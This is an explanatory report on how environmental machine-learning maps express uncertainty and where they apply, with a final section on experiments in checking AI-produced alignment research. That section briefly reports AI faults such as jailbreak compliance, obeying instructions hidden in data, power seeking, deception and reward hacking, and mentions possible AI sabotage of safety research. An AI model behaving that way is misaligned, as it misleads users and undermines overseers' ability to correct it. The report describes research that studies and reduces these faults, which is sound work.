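The main objection to uncertainty maps is that they show the model's uncertainty, not the map's accuracy. WorldCereal's developers concede this about their own confidence layer. The objection holds for any uncertainty range that nobody has tested. A coverage test partly addresses it by checking how often measurements fall within the ranges, but the result applies only to places like those tested.

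For a region with no reference data, Sialelli and colleagues suggest leaving a different region or a whole biome out of the training data, then checking whether the ranges widen in the omitted area and still contain the measurements. If that is impossible, they say the documentation should state that the uncertainty is unverified. They also propose publishing a second map that shows where each of these applies.

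Prediction intervals that are too narrow can still rank places from more to less reliable. *Below-ground Fungal Biodiversity Can be Monitored Using Self-Supervised Learning Satellite Features* (2026) describes a model that predicts the number of fungal species in soil. Its 90% intervals contained only 85.4% of held-back values, but wider intervals tended to have larger errors (a correlation of 0.47). In the quarter of samples with the lowest predicted richness, the average interval was 61 species wide and the average error was 7 species. In the highest quarter, the average interval was 202 species wide and the average error was 72. Some of this is expected, because errors can be larger where there are more species, and predicted richness alone would give a similar ranking.

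Users who want to hide the least reliable cells or decide where to send field teams only need the cells ranked correctly by uncertainty, while carbon accounting needs the ranges themselves to be correct. But the ranking may fail where users need it most. In the Netherlands, wider SoilGrids intervals generally went with larger errors. In New Zealand, nearly all the intervals were wide, and their width was unrelated to the errors. In Estonia, width was only weakly related to how unfamiliar the conditions were, so a narrow interval does not show that the model is predicting for familiar conditions.

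### What map users do with the ranges

There is little evidence on whether people act on uncertainty maps. Nowosad and colleagues write that it "remains unclear" how users best take in reported uncertainty, and that there are no clear recommendations for different kinds of decisions. They mention one recent exception, Courteille's 2025 study of ways to show uncertainty on soil quality maps for land-use planning.

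The way SoilGrids presents its uncertainty could easily mislead people. Its website divides the width of each interval by the median prediction and labels the result from low to high. Lilburne and colleagues point out that a soil with a median of 10% clay and an interval 10 points wide gets the same ratio as one with a median of 90% and an interval 90 points wide. The first prediction is quite precise and the second is nearly worthless. They would label each cell by the interval's width instead, from "good" for intervals of up to 10 points to "poor" for those over 50.

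In some areas, the rules require a range even if readers find it hard to interpret. Countries participating in REDD+ must report changes in forest carbon with quantified uncertainty, and carbon markets depend on similar figures. Ranges that are too narrow make carbon credits look more certain than they are, while overly wide ones waste money on verification.

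## Marking where a model has no basis for its predictions

A model can give a narrow error range for a place unlike any in its training data, so mapmakers need another way to find such places. Some are obvious, such as Antarctica, which many global maps leave out. To find less obvious ones, a mapmaker can check whether each predictor stays within its range in the training data, but this misses new combinations of values. For example, the training data may include cold places and wet places but nowhere that is both.

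*Predicting into unknown space?* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2021) proposed a check that uses all the predictors together. It marks the area of applicability, the part of a map where conditions are similar enough to the training data for the cross-validation score to apply. Chemists already set similar limits on models that predict the properties of molecules.

### How to draw the area

The method needs no new measurements:

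1. Put the predictors on a common scale by subtracting each one's average over the training points and dividing by its standard deviation.
2. Multiply each predictor by its importance in the model, for example the increase in the model's squared error when its values are shuffled.
3. Measure the distance in predictor space from a map cell to its nearest training point.
4. Divide this by the average distance between all pairs of training points. The result is the cell's dissimilarity index.
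5. Calculate the same index for each training point, using the nearest training point in a different cross-validation fold. Discard the outliers and take the largest remaining value as the threshold.
6. Mask every cell with an index above the threshold.

Suppose a model uses rainfall, with an importance of 1.2, and slope, with an importance of 1.8. A cell differs from its nearest training point by two standard deviations in rainfall and one in slope. The distance is

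√[(1.2 × 2)² + (1.8 × 1)²] = √(5.76 + 3.24) = 3.0

If the average distance between training points is 2.0, the index is 3.0 / 2.0 = 1.5, which means the cell is further from its nearest training point than training points are from each other on average.

Meyer and Pebesma set the threshold using the outlier rule from box plots, which discards values more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the 75th percentile. If the middle half of the training points' values runs from 0.20 to 0.44, the rule discards values above 0.44 + 1.5 × 0.24 = 0.80. If the largest value left is 0.8, that is the threshold, and the mapmaker masks the cell. The cell would need a training point within a distance of 1.6 to stay on the map.

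### Why the choice of folds changes the area

The threshold depends on how unfamiliar the test points were during cross-validation. Suppose training points in the same bog are 0.2 apart in predictor space, and the nearest other bog is 1.6 away. With random folds, most test points have a neighbour from their own bog in the training data, so their index is 0.2 / 2.0 = 0.1. If the mapmaker holds back whole bogs, the index is 1.6 / 2.0 = 0.8. A map cell with an index of 0.5 is therefore outside the area under random folds but inside it with whole bogs held back.

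Meyer and Pebesma demonstrated this on an artificial map of Europe, with 500 training points in 50 clusters:

| Folds | Area of applicability | Estimated RMSE | True RMSE inside the area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Small | 0.019 | 0.022 |
| Whole clusters | Much larger | 0.036 | 0.046 |

Each score was roughly right for its own area, though somewhat optimistic. So random cross-validation of clustered data gives a meaningful score, but only for places much like the clusters.

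### Errors inside and outside the area

Meyer and Pebesma tested the method on 972 artificial mapping tasks. They calculated 81 simulated variables from European climate data and trained random forests on 25 to 100 random points. The cross-validation error matched the true error on average inside the area, but the true error was much larger outside it.

In one task with 50 training points, the mapped values ran from 0 to 1 and cross-validation gave an RMSE of 0.08. The true RMSE was 0.07 inside the area, 0.44 outside it and 0.10 over the whole map. These figures imply that only about 3% of the cells were outside but contributed about half of the total squared error. The index was especially high in the Alps and on Norway's west coast. A small random sample can easily include no points from such places. With 50 points, the chance of missing any particular 3% of a map is about one in five.

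Linnenbrink and colleagues also found better agreement between estimated and true error inside the area when they reran the Amazon simulation in 2026. The result is less clear in Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of local training data point densities*, who used 100 training points on another artificial map of Europe and chose the folds by kNNDM, the distance-matching method:

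| Training points | Estimated RMSE | True RMSE inside the area | True RMSE of the whole map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.054 | 0.044 | 0.101 |
| Clustered | 0.105 | 0.078 | 0.109 |

For the clustered points, the cross-validation score matched the model's performance on the whole map better than its performance on the unmasked area. The folds probably already made the test about as hard as predicting the whole map, so masking the hardest cells left the score too pessimistic for the rest. Masking helps most when the score is too optimistic for the whole map.

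### Masks on real maps

Ludwig and colleagues calculated the area of applicability for the three global maps they had reproduced. Training the models on fewer predictors enlarged it considerably. Part of this gain may be automatic, because fewer predictors leave fewer ways for a cell to differ from the training data. The larger area is a real improvement only if the discarded predictors don't matter in the newly included places. The models' accuracy held steady in densely sampled regions, but that doesn't show whether the predictors matter in the newly included places, which are mostly elsewhere.

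Maxwell, Spalding and colleagues (2024), in *Soil carbon in the world's tidal marshes*, masked parts of their map before publishing it. They had data from 3,710 locations, more than 85% of them in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Many of the cells they removed were in the tropics, and they warn that their map may underestimate the carbon stored there. The mask covered more cells for soil below 30 cm, where they had fewer measurements.

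The blanks probably have little effect on the global total. Multiplying the map's average of 268 tonnes of carbon per hectare by the 52,880 km² of known marsh gives 1.42 billion tonnes, close to the published 1.44 billion. The blanks matter more to a tropical country that wants to know about its own marshes.

The mask shows where an error estimate applies, but predictions there can still be poor. For the top 30 cm of soil, Maxwell and colleagues predict an average of 83 tonnes per hectare, with an average expected error of 45.

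Researchers also use the method to decide how far they can extend a model. *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage* applies the method across the whole Carpathian range to find forests similar to those in its smaller study area.

### When an important predictor is missing

The index compares places only by the predictors in the model. Carbon in tidal marshes can vary with plant species, but Maxwell and colleagues had no global map of those species. Two marshes may have the same climate, elevation and greenness but different plants. If the training data include only one of them, the other still gets an index of zero, and the model predicts the same carbon for both.

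Meyer and Pebesma accept this, and call the area a precondition for reliable predictions but not a guarantee. Their simulations could not reveal the problem, because Meyer and Pebesma calculated the imaginary variables from the same climate data they gave the models. They expect the index to track errors less closely when the predictors explain little. The central African forest may be such a case, because Ploton and colleagues' predictors were almost useless there beyond 100 km from the training data. A cell could therefore have familiar predictor values and still get a poor prediction.

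Geographic distance offers some protection because nearby places tend to share conditions that nobody has mapped. Schumacher and colleagues mention a global study of plant diversity that limited its predictions this way. Such a limit has the opposite drawback of excluding distant places that are similar. A mapmaker could publish how far each place is from the field data, both geographically and in its mapped conditions.

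A prediction with a high index can still be right. For example, if rain beyond a certain amount has no further effect on tree growth, a model trained in moderately wet places may do well in very wet ones. Meyer and Pebesma would still mask the cells in those very wet places, because nobody has tested the model in such conditions.

### How arbitrary the threshold is

The box-plot rule is a convention, and nothing about map errors requires it. Schumacher and colleagues use it too, but leave other ways of setting the threshold for future research. The threshold also varies slightly with the software used, since rOpenSci, which hosts research software, reports that its waywiser package gives a slightly higher one than CAST, which Meyer and her colleagues maintain.

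Other choices can matter more. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (Meyer, Milà and colleagues, 2024) describes software that lets users omit the importance weights and choose the distance measure. In the 2021 example, the weighted index had a correlation of 0.71 with the true error, compared with 0.62 for the unweighted index. Meyer and Pebesma acknowledge that the weighting has no formal statistical justification and that different measures of importance give different areas.

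Changing a predictor's scale can alter the mask even when it doesn't affect the predictions. The gap between 100 and 200 mm of rain is the same as the gap between 2,000 and 2,100 mm on an ordinary scale, but about 14 times as wide on a logarithmic scale. A random forest uses only the order of the values, so its predictions stay the same on either scale, but the distances in predictor space, which determine the mask, change.

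Meyer and Pebesma suggest letting users set the limit by the error they can tolerate. The mapmaker repeats the cross-validation with folds that range from very similar to very different, then fits a curve relating the index to the error. A user who can accept an RMSE of 0.05 keeps only the cells with an index below the value that the curve matches to that error. Testing on less familiar conditions also extends the area, and in the example with 50 clusters it raised the highest usable index from 0.50 to 0.79.

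Within the area, however, the curve predicts differences in error poorly, accounting on average for only 21% of the variation in the true error across the 972 tasks. The index is better at finding places where the model may fail badly than at ranking the other places by error.

### Counting similar training points

One reason for this weakness is that the index depends on a single training point. Two cells can have the same index even if one resembles forty training points and the other only one, which might be an oddity or a recording error. Schumacher and colleagues therefore count the training points within the threshold distance of each cell, and call this count the local point density. It is zero for any cell outside the area.

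In their simulation, they used each measure to predict the RMSE of groups of cells inside the area, then compared the predictions with the true values:

| Training points | R² using the dissimilarity index | R² using the local point density |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Clustered | 0.40 | 0.71 |

Cells with few similar training points had larger errors than the cross-validation score suggested, and cells with many had smaller ones. Error estimates based on the count were also far too high in some places. There is less evidence for the count than for the original index, because the count was tested on only one simulated variable and two layouts of points. It uses the same threshold and predictors as the index, so it also fails to account for predictors missing from the model.

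The team also applied both measures to a map of plant species richness in South America, based on 703 survey locations. The index was highest in Patagonia, parts of the Andes and stretches of the west coast, and some of these places fell outside the area. Predictions for the western Amazon seemed reliable according to the index, but they relied on very few similar locations.

### Blank cells or warnings

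Masking tends to remove the regions with the least data, where people may have no other source of information. In *Ways forward for Machine Learning to make useful global environmental datasets*, Hengl and colleagues argue that the climate and biodiversity crises are too urgent for policymakers to wait for perfect data. They would keep doubtful cells on the map and label them with a measure of extrapolation.

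Hengl and colleagues were responding to Meyer and Pebesma, who had warned earlier in 2022 that error estimates based on the spread of a model's own predictions can be as meaningless as the predictions. Meyer and Pebesma consider it "not congruent with basic scientific integrity" to distribute global maps without reliable error estimates or limits. Mahoney, in *Building Trust in Machine Learning Outputs*, gives a more practical reason for marking a map's limits. His team masked its map of forest biomass in New York State, hoping people would trust the model elsewhere if the team admitted where it fails. He offers no evidence that users respond this way.

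The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because the dissimilarity index is a measure of extrapolation of the kind Hengl and colleagues want. A mapmaker can publish the predictions, the index and the mask as separate layers. Maxwell and colleagues did something similar by masking their main maps and putting the original predictions in a supplement.

Which version is better depends on the use. Someone deciding whether to restore a particular marsh may be better off with a blank than with a number nobody can vouch for. But a country's carbon total needs a value for every marsh, because leaving a marsh out of the sum amounts to assuming it holds no carbon.

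## Targeted field sampling

Field teams can make only a limited number of visits, and the best places to go depend on whether they want to improve the model, estimate the map's accuracy or find something rare. Visits chosen for one of these aims can serve another badly. Masks and uncertainty maps show where a model's predictions are least reliable, but those places are not always the best ones to visit.

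### Visits that improve the model

A model usually learns more from a measurement in new conditions than from another in familiar ones. Feature space coverage sampling therefore spreads field visits across the range of predictor values. If a team can make 50 visits, a computer sorts the map's cells into 50 groups, each with similar conditions, and the team visits the most typical cell in each group.

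Suppose rainfall is the only predictor. Nine tenths of a region gets between 600 and 800 mm a year, and the wettest tenth gets between 800 and 2,000 mm, with all amounts equally common within each part. Ten random visits would include one to the wettest tenth on average, and about a third of the time they would include none. The coverage design puts six of the ten visits there, because that tenth contains most of the rainfall range.

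A team can also sample where the model's prediction intervals are widest. This helps if the intervals are wide because the model lacks data, but not if the cause is noise. The dissimilarity index shows more directly where conditions differ from the training data, although the model may already predict well in some of those places.

In *Sampling design optimization for soil mapping with random forest*, Wadoux, Brus and Heuvelink (2019) compared several sampling designs. They took subsets of a large European soil survey, trained a random forest on each to predict soil carbon, and tested it on other parts of the survey. For the most sharply targeted design, they searched for the subset that gave the smallest prediction error. This was worthwhile for small samples, but its advantage shrank as the samples grew. No field team could use this design, because it requires knowing the soil carbon at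 every candidate site in advance. Its results are better read as a rough upper limit on what a team could gain by sampling where a model is uncertain. For larger samples, the researchers recommend spreading the points evenly over the space of the most important predictors.

Another targeted design, conditioned Latin hypercube sampling, did worse than simple random sampling. This design is popular in soil mapping and picks sites so that their mix of values for each predictor matches the region's. Wadoux and colleagues also found that when the test set was small, the comparison was very sensitive to how they split the data. A single trial in which one design beats another is therefore weak evidence that it is better.

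### Visits to places where a model predicts a rare species

Random visits are a poor way to find a rare plant. Suppose it grows in 1% of a region's cells, and 60% of those cells are among the 5% that a model rates most suitable. A hundred visits to random cells would find it about once, while a hundred to random cells within the top 5% would find it about 12 times.

Guisan and colleagues (2006) tried this in *Using niche-based models to improve the sampling of rare species*. They modelled the habitat of an endangered plant in Switzerland, searched remote places the model rated highly, and found new populations. In a simulation, the model-based search did 1.8 to 4 times as well as simple random sampling, depending on the measure of success. They estimate that it could cut field time by up to 70%.

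Models can also lead people to species they were not built to predict. In *Predicting distributions of known and unknown reptile species in Madagascar*, Raxworthy and colleagues (2003) modelled the ranges of Madagascar's chameleons from 621 records. At 11 recently surveyed sites, the models based on modern records were right in 85.1% of cases. The models predicted known species in three areas outside their recorded ranges, and fieldwork in those areas found seven chameleon species new to science. An accuracy test would have counted such predictions as errors. The areas were clearly worth visiting, but much of Madagascar was poorly explored, so without visits to random places for comparison, nobody can tell how many of the discoveries were due to the models.

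A high success rate in such a search is weak evidence that the map is complete. In the invented example, 40% of the cells where the plant grows lie outside the top 5%, so the team would never find them by searching only that top 5%.

### Why targeted visits misstate accuracy

Suppose a map has a million cells, and its squared error is 1 on 90% of the land and 9 on the difficult remainder. The true mean squared error is

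0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8

A team that wants to know more about the difficult land makes 200 visits, choosing 100 cells at random from each part. If it simply averages the squared errors, it gets (1 + 9) / 2 = 5.0, nearly three times the true value. The estimate is too high because the difficult land is a tenth of the region but accounts for half of the visits.

The usual weighting by inclusion probability corrects this. Each visit stands for 9,000 cells on the easy land or 1,000 on the difficult land, and the weighted average is

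(100 × 9,000 × 1 + 100 × 1,000 × 9) / 1,000,000 = 1.8

If the team had sampled only the difficult land, it would have reported 9.0, and no weighting could have corrected that, because the rest of the region would have had no chance of being sampled. A coverage design has the same problem because it picks only the most typical cell of each group. Its measurements are good for training a model but can't provide a design-based estimate of accuracy.

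If the team also uses the visits to retrain the model, the errors it measured describe the old map, not the new one.

### Favouring uncertain cases without bias

*Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) turns this kind of weighting into a general method. The method puts most of the labeling effort into cases where a model is unsure and still gives an unbiased estimate of an average, such as the mean peat depth of a region. It extends prediction-powered inference, which in its basic form gives every case the same chance of being labeled.

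The team first gives each cell i a probability πᵢ of a visit, and then lets chance decide. With f(Xᵢ) as the model's prediction and Yᵢ as the true value, the estimate is

(1/n) Σ [ f(Xᵢ) + ξᵢ × (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ)) / πᵢ ]

where n is the number of cells, and ξᵢ is 1 if the team visits the cell and 0 if it does not. Suppose the model predicts 50 cm of peat in a cell that really has 70 cm, and the cell has a 1 in 10 chance of a visit. If nobody goes, the cell counts as 50. If someone goes, it counts as 50 + 20 / 0.1 = 250. On average it counts as 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 250 = 70, which is the true depth. The same is true of every cell, however bad the predictions are, provided πᵢ is above zero wherever the model could be wrong.

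The choice of probabilities affects only the precision. Zrnic and Candès show that the best rule makes πᵢ proportional to the model's typical error (RMSE) for cells with the same features. Nobody knows those errors in advance, so the method uses a substitute. For a quantity such as depth, a second model trained on past data predicts the size of the first model's errors. For two classes, the substitute is an uncertainty score equal to twice the smaller class probability. A cell with a 50% chance of being peaty scores 1 and a cell with a 95% chance scores 0.1, so the first is ten times as likely to be visited.

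In the invented region, the typical error is 1 on the easy land and 3 on the difficult land, so each difficult cell should have three times the chance of a visit. The table shows how many visits are needed under different rules to match the precision of 100 visits with equal chances, assuming the team visits only a tiny share of the cells.

| Chance of a visit | Visits needed |
|---|---|
| The same everywhere | 100 |
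| Half of the visits in each part | 100 |
| Three times as high on difficult land (the best rule) | 80 |
| Halfway between the best rule and equal chances | 83 |
| A third as high on difficult land (scores the wrong way round) | 187 |
| Halfway between the wrong rule and equal chances | 122 |

The team that split its visits equally gained nothing for this purpose because it made too many of them to the difficult land. Even the best rule saves only a fifth of the visits, though it would save more if the errors varied more from place to place.

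Zrnic and Candès report that active inference can save more than 80% of the labels that classical methods need. But those methods use no model, so the figure combines the benefits of using predictions and of choosing where to label.

The same formula can estimate a map's accuracy if Yᵢ is the squared error in a cell and f(Xᵢ) is a guess at that squared error. The best cells to visit are then those where the guess is least reliable, which are not necessarily those with the largest error.

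In another version, the team goes through the cases one at a time, sets each probability before seeing the label, and retrains the model as labels arrive. The same labels can therefore improve the model and still give a valid estimate of the region's average. They do not give the accuracy of the final map, because each correction applies to the model as it was at that step.

### When the uncertainty scores are wrong

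The last two rows of the table show the main danger, which is that the model may be confident where it is wrong. The team then rarely visits those cells, and each visit that does find a large error gets a very large weight. The estimate is still right on average but varies widely between samples. Zrnic and Candès therefore mix their rule with one that gives every cell the same chance of a visit, weighting the two equally by default when the model keeps learning during sampling. In the invented region, this mix keeps most of the saving when the scores are good and avoids most of the loss when they are bad.

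In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) estimated a US presidential candidate's approval rate from a post-election survey, using a model trained on so few answers that its uncertainty scores were poor. Over 500 repetitions, targeting people with high uncertainty scores gave less precise results than choosing people at random. The confidence intervals still contained the true rate about 90% of the time, as intended, so the poor scores reduced precision without making the method invalid.

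Their method chooses the mixture from the data. It estimates how large the model's errors are for different kinds of cases, allows for those estimates being wrong, and picks the mixture that does best in the worst case it considers. It beat both random and ordinary active sampling in the survey. In theory it is never worse than random sampling, but the proof assumes large samples and good estimates of the errors. A field team with a few dozen measurements from a new region may not have such estimates. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) also describes active inference as brittle when the scores are noisy, and proposes learning a smooth rule that turns scores into probabilities.

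These researchers tested their methods on surveys, census records, protein data and medical images, where all cases are about equally easy to label. In fieldwork, some places cost more to reach than others. According to a standard result in survey statistics, each place's chance of being sampled should be divided by the square root of the cost of reaching it. If the difficult land in the invented region is mountainous and each visit there costs nine times as much, this cancels the factor of three, and equal chances are best. Landowners' refusals also change the planned probabilities, as they do in any random sample.

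### The 2025 maps of mycorrhizal fungi

Maps of mycorrhizal fungi show how a real project can combine these aims. These fungi live in and around plant roots and trade nutrients from the soil for carbon. Satellites can't detect them, so researchers have to collect soil and read the DNA in it. *Global hotspots of mycorrhizal fungal richness are poorly protected* (Van Nuland, Averill and colleagues, 2025) used nearly 25,000 soil samples from 130 countries to map two groups. Arbuscular fungi live with about 80% of plant species and dominate in tropical forests, grasslands and cropland, while ectomycorrhizal fungi live mostly with trees and dominate in northern forests.

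After quality checks, the team had 3,234 samples for arbuscular fungi and 17,519 for ectomycorrhizal fungi. Temperate forests were the most heavily sampled environment in both sets. The team then used random forests with 24 predictors, such as temperature and soil carbon, to estimate richness, the number of species in a 100 m² plot, for every square kilometre of vegetated land. A second pair of maps shows rarity, a score that is high where a sample contains many species found in few other samples.

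The team tested the models by random cross-validation and by kNNDM, which matches the distances in the test to those in the map:

| Map | R², random cross-validation | R², kNNDM |
|---|---|---|
| Arbuscular richness | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Ectomycorrhizal richness | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Arbuscular rarity | 0.56 | −2.55 |
| Ectomycorrhizal rarity | 0.61 | 0.19 |

The samples are clustered, so the right-hand column is probably the better guide. At an R² of 0.20, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than if the map showed the average everywhere. At an R² of −2.55, the mean squared error is about three and a half times as large as with the average. Van Nuland and colleagues suggest that the reference list of arbuscular species may be too coarse to capture rarity. They deserve credit for using the kNNDM scores to choose their final models, but they call the richness predictions robust based on the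 random scores.

The best-known result is that only 9.5% of richness hotspots (the 5% of cells with the highest richness) lie in protected areas. The figure is 5.1% for arbuscular fungi and 13.9% for ectomycorrhizal fungi. The areas given in the paper imply that at most about 15% of the map is protected, so about the same share of randomly scattered hotspots would be protected. The ectomycorrhizal figure is therefore close to what chance would give, while the arbuscular figure is well below it. Random errors in the map would tend to hide such a gap, but a systematic error in the poorly sampled tropics could create one.

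### Where the fungal maps are uncertain

Van Nuland and colleagues published two warnings for each map cell, one of which is the disagreement among 100 models trained on resampled data. For richness, the standard deviation across models was mostly below 6% of the prediction, which suggests more accuracy than the R² of 0.20 supports. The models can agree and still be wrong because their training data have the same gaps.

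The other warning measures extrapolation. The team compressed the predictors into 13 or 14 combined axes and plotted the training samples on every possible pair of them, which makes 78 plots for arbuscular fungi. A cell's score is the share of plots in which it falls outside the outline of the samples. The team then combined this with the distance to the sampling sites, giving distance twice the weight, and hatched the most poorly represented areas on the map. For arbuscular fungi these include northern India, the Tibetan plateau, Indonesia and parts of the Amazon. Smaller areas in sub-Saharan Africa, northern Canada and Southeast Asia stand out for ectomycorrhizal fungi. The public version, SPUN's *Underground Atlas*, has a layer for areas of high uncertainty. (SPUN is the Society for the Protection of Underground Networks, the research organisation that led the project.)

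To see where more sampling might change the results, the team also ran its rarity models as if every place had been sampled as heavily as the best-sampled one. The hotspots of arbuscular rarity stayed much the same, but those of ectomycorrhizal rarity moved a good deal, especially in tundra and tropical forest. The team therefore expects new samples there to reveal hotspots that the present data miss, though only fieldwork can test this.

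A later map gives a rough idea of how well a lack of nearby samples identifies bad predictions. *Below-ground Fungal Biodiversity Can be Monitored Using Self-Supervised Learning Satellite Features* predicts ectomycorrhizal richness from satellite data and about 12,000 samples in Europe and Asia. The tenth of samples with the largest errors accounted for 39.7% of the total error. They had on average 8 other samples within a kilometre, while the rest had 87. But the tenth with the fewest neighbours accounted for only about 17% of the total error, compared with the 10% expected by chance and the 39.7% that perfect targeting would capture.

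### Unsampled ecosystems and a map of network density

*Advancing knowledge on the biogeography of arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi* (2025) divides the world's land into 848 ecoregions, areas with distinct climates and communities of species, and finds no soil samples for arbuscular fungi in 617 of them, or 73%. More than half of the ecoregions in Mediterranean woodland and temperate broadleaf forest have samples, but fewer than a quarter of those in deserts, tundra and temperate grassland do. SPUN's *Over 70% of global ecosystems remain unsampled for critical underground fungi* publicized the study in February 2026.

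The count covers one public database, so some of these places may have samples that nobody has shared. A model may also do quite well in an ecoregion without samples if that ecoregion closely resembles one that has them. Counting ecoregions is a simple way to choose where to sample, but it does not measure how much of the map is wrong.

In *Global density and biomass of arbuscular mycorrhizal fungal networks*, published in June 2026, Stewart, Bisot and colleagues mapped a different quantity, the length of fungal threads in the soil, using 322 studies with more than 16,000 soil cores. The underlying *Arbuscular mycorrhizal fungal mycelial density database* contains over 4,000 field measurements. They estimate that the world's topsoil holds 110 quadrillion kilometres of living threads, with a standard deviation of 13 quadrillion, and that these weigh about 300 million tonnes. To convert length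 into weight, they used a robot to measure more than 300,000 threads, but these came from only five strains of three fungi, according to SPUN's *A Hidden Infrastructure*.

SPUN highlights that, in the map, wild grasslands have networks more than a third denser than those in tropical broadleaf forests, and large-scale cropland has networks about 50% less dense. SPUN warns that the map's predictions are less certain in regions where nobody has taken a core, and Stewart and colleagues identify undersampled ecosystems that need more fieldwork. The global total has a standard deviation of 12%, but the error in any one of those ecosystems could be larger.

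### Expeditions, and the test that is still missing

SPUN pays local researchers to fill the gaps. Its *Underground Explorers* lists 193 grants in 69 countries and 6,400 new samples from underexplored ecosystems, almost twice the number used to make the 2025 map of arbuscular fungi. SPUN also runs its own expeditions to places such as Ghana, Kazakhstan, Lesotho and the Atacama Desert.

The grant holders choose their own research questions. One Canadian project will compare soil fungi at nine restored and nine unrestored sites after a wildfire. Letting grant holders choose is a sensible way to involve people who know the land. Their samples will probably improve the models because they come from new conditions. But they are not a probability sample, so the map's average error at the sampled sites would not be an estimate of its accuracy, even in those regions.

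Soil samples from the expeditions could still show whether the published predictions hold at the places people visited. As of early December 2026, SPUN does not appear to have published such a comparison for either the 2025 maps or the 2026 density map. Van Nuland and colleagues described independent field checks as an ongoing effort, with priority for undersampled environments, rugged landscapes, threatened places and regions where predictions are uncertain despite plenty of data. In February 2026, SPUN still wrote that the models "require validation". People are collecting soil in neglected places, but the expeditions do not yet provide evidence that the maps were right about those places.

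Field samples are hard to compare fairly with the maps. The maps give the expected richness of a 100 m² plot anywhere in a square kilometre, while laboratories usually extract DNA from less than a gram of soil. A single sample that falls short of the prediction might come from an unusual plot, so a team would need to sample several plots in each cell to judge the prediction. The number of species found also depends on the laboratory method, and the maps' predictions are for one particular combination of sequencing machine, soil mass and sample area.

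SPUN intends to use the new samples to extend its maps. Even after retraining, it can test the 2025 predictions against any samples that were not used to train the 2025 models, but a fair test of the next version will need samples kept out of that version's training data.

Researchers could start without new fieldwork. The ectomycorrhizal map used the fourth release of GlobalFungi, a public database of fungal DNA from soil and other samples. *Global distribution and biogeography of ericoid mycorrhizal fungi* reports that the fifth release has more than 80,000 samples. Any suitable samples added since the fourth release could serve as an independent test. Because other scientists chose where to collect them, the result would be clearest for well-studied regions and weakest for the hatched areas on the map.

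## Experiments on checking AI-produced research

AI systems now produce research faster than experts can assess it. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems whose output is too plentiful or too difficult for people to check directly. Experiments so far have gone well when a computer can score the research, but even experts often disagree when they have to judge it themselves.

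The load of checking papers is visible at arXiv, where scientists post papers, usually before peer review. In October 2026 it limited each author to two new papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the cap a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and according to Times Higher Education they still rose to 42,152 in October. The moderators are volunteers, and The Decoder, reporting on an earlier rule change, said arXiv lacks the resources for in-depth quality checks. Many of these papers made little use of AI, and moderators only screen them, which takes far less time than finding out whether their results are true.

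### Work with a cheap test and work without one

The shortage matters less for some kinds of research. If an AI system writes a proof in Lean, a language for formal mathematics, a program can check every step, however long the proof is. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but the statement is usually much shorter than the proof. Code that is supposed to run faster is nearly as easy to test.

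No program can check a claim that a safety technique will still work on more capable systems that do not exist yet. An expert has to judge the argument, or someone has to run new experiments. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that automated safety research could get such claims wrong even if no AI system sabotages it, because of systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. A team with a convincing wrong answer will go ahead with a system it could have held back if it had known the problem was unsolved.

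High scores on standard tests do not guarantee good work on tasks like these, which are harder to check. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tried six models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. This is only one employer's standard, but the tasks were real.

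### Ten faults that a computer can score

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, deliberately chose research with a cheap test. They had AI agents correct ten faults in small language models, all of which benchmarks can measure:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- complying with jailbreaks, which are harmful requests in disguise
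- obeying instructions hidden in a document or other data
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination, or making claims that a source does not support
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed measure of success
- concealing uncertainty

For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, described it in a short paper and trained the small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the result. The agents could build on each other's methods.

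The score for one benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

If a model was honest in 40% of test cases before training and 70% afterwards, the method closed half of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed across three to five benchmarks. For shares of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, the geometric mean is 0.32, while the ordinary average is 0.43. A method that made no progress on one benchmark had an overall score of zero, so an agent could not score well by improving results on only one benchmark.

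The agents never saw the test questions, and the scoring program disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. Chen and colleagues also withheld one further benchmark per fault from the agents, and the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on all ten. They then tested the chosen methods with Petri, an automated auditor designed to provoke bad behaviour in conversation. The methods reduced almost every fault there too, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. The Petri results are the strongest evidence, because the team did not use them to choose the methods.

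In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This evidence is weaker because the agent was trying to raise the Petri score itself.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea that passed the check on general abilities scored above zero.

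The comparison favoured the agents, as the team acknowledges. The agents could test a method, see its score and try again, while the researchers submitted an idea and never saw its score. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods per fault, compared with about four human ideas. Even if all the methods were equally good, random variation would put the highest of 150 scores about 2.6 standard deviations above the true value on average, and the highest of four about one. Some of the agents' lead may therefore be luck, though luck would not explain their success on the secret benchmarks.

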